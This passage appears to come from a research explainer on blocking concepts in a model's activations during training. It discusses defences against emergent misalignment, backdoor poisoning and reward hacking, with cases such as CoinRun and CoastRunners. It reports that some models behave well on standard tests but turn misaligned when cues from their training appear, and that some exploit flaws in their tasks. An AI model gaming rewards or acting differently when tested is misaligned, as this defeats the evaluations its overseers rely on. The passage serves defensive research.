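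These results are fairly weak evidence against concept ablation as a first choice. The confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers were testing a method of their own. They also chose the best of several versions of some competing methods but describe only one version of concept ablation. That version took its directions from a model trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait, so it did not exactly replicate the original method.

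Changing the training data may be easier. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five other safeguards. Mixing in ordinary examples worked best overall, when the examples were chosen by how much an aligned model's predictions of them differed from a misaligned model's. This resembles scattering coins in CoinRun, which also changes the training data.

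Testing only on standard questions can make any method seem to have worked when it hasn't. *Conditional misalignment* reports models that behaved well on such questions but became misaligned again when the questions included cues from their training. Tests of a model trained with a temporary block should therefore also include questions with such cues.

### When another route is available

Blocking a concept helps a model learn the intended task only if the model can fit the data without that concept. The biographies met this condition, since a classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. Fel and colleagues found a similar result with photographs of land and water birds whose backgrounds always matched the type of bird. When they froze the image network and projected out the background, accuracy came close to that of a classifier trained on balanced photographs. They needed only 64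 birds shown on both backgrounds to find the direction to remove, and no counterexamples with labels for the birds.

The backdoor data had no such alternative, because the poisoned examples pair a trigger with the attacker's response and a model can fit them only by giving that response. The low success rates therefore suggest either that the models did not learn those examples, or that what they learned stopped working without the block. Either outcome is fine when the goal is to prevent a backdoor, but would be a failure if the expert wanted the model to learn a better way of doing the same task.

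Removing a concept also fails if the model can fit the data just as easily with another unwanted one. Suppose the nurses' biographies were always shorter than the professors', and length was twice as easy to detect as profession. If the expert blocked only gender, training would give length 0.8 of the score and profession 0.2. A male nurse with a long biography would score −0.6, and the classifier would still call him a professor. The UrbanCars networks failed this way when researchers corrected for the background alone.

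Models that keep training can also learn other ways to represent a blocked concept, as Fel and colleagues and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) report.

### Blocking a concept in an agent

The same conditions would apply to an agent. Pong met them, because the ball was an easy and correct alternative to the opponent's paddle. CoinRun would be harder, because if an expert blocked only the position of the end wall, the agent could still earn the full reward on the original levels by always running right. The expert would have to block every such cue or move the coin in some levels.

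A temporary block would also do little to fix a wrong reward. In CoastRunners, further training could lead the boat back to the lagoon once the block was lifted.

An alternative is to change the reward. When training language models by reinforcement learning, Fel and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when a model's activations indicated that it was exploiting a flaw in the task. This suppressed the exploitation while preserving honest performance, and the effect extended to another task. Unlike this penalty, a projection removes the concept at the chosen layer however much reward the exploit earns.
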